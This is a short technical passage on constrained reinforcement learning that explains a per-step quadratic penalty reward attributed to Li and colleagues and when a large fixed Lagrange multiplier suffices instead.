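For training, Li and colleagues add a quadratic penalty to each step's reward, which becomes

r − λ·max(0, c) − (β/2)·max(0, c)².

This is a fixed per-step reward, unlike the augmented Lagrangian for a total budget, so ordinary reinforcement-learning software can maximize it for given λ and β. Li and colleagues show that the resulting policy's reward approaches the constrained optimum as β grows, if some optimal policy never has a positive cost. In a finite problem where some policy avoids all positive costs, a large enough fixed λ recovers the best such policy, so the quadratic term is unnecessary.
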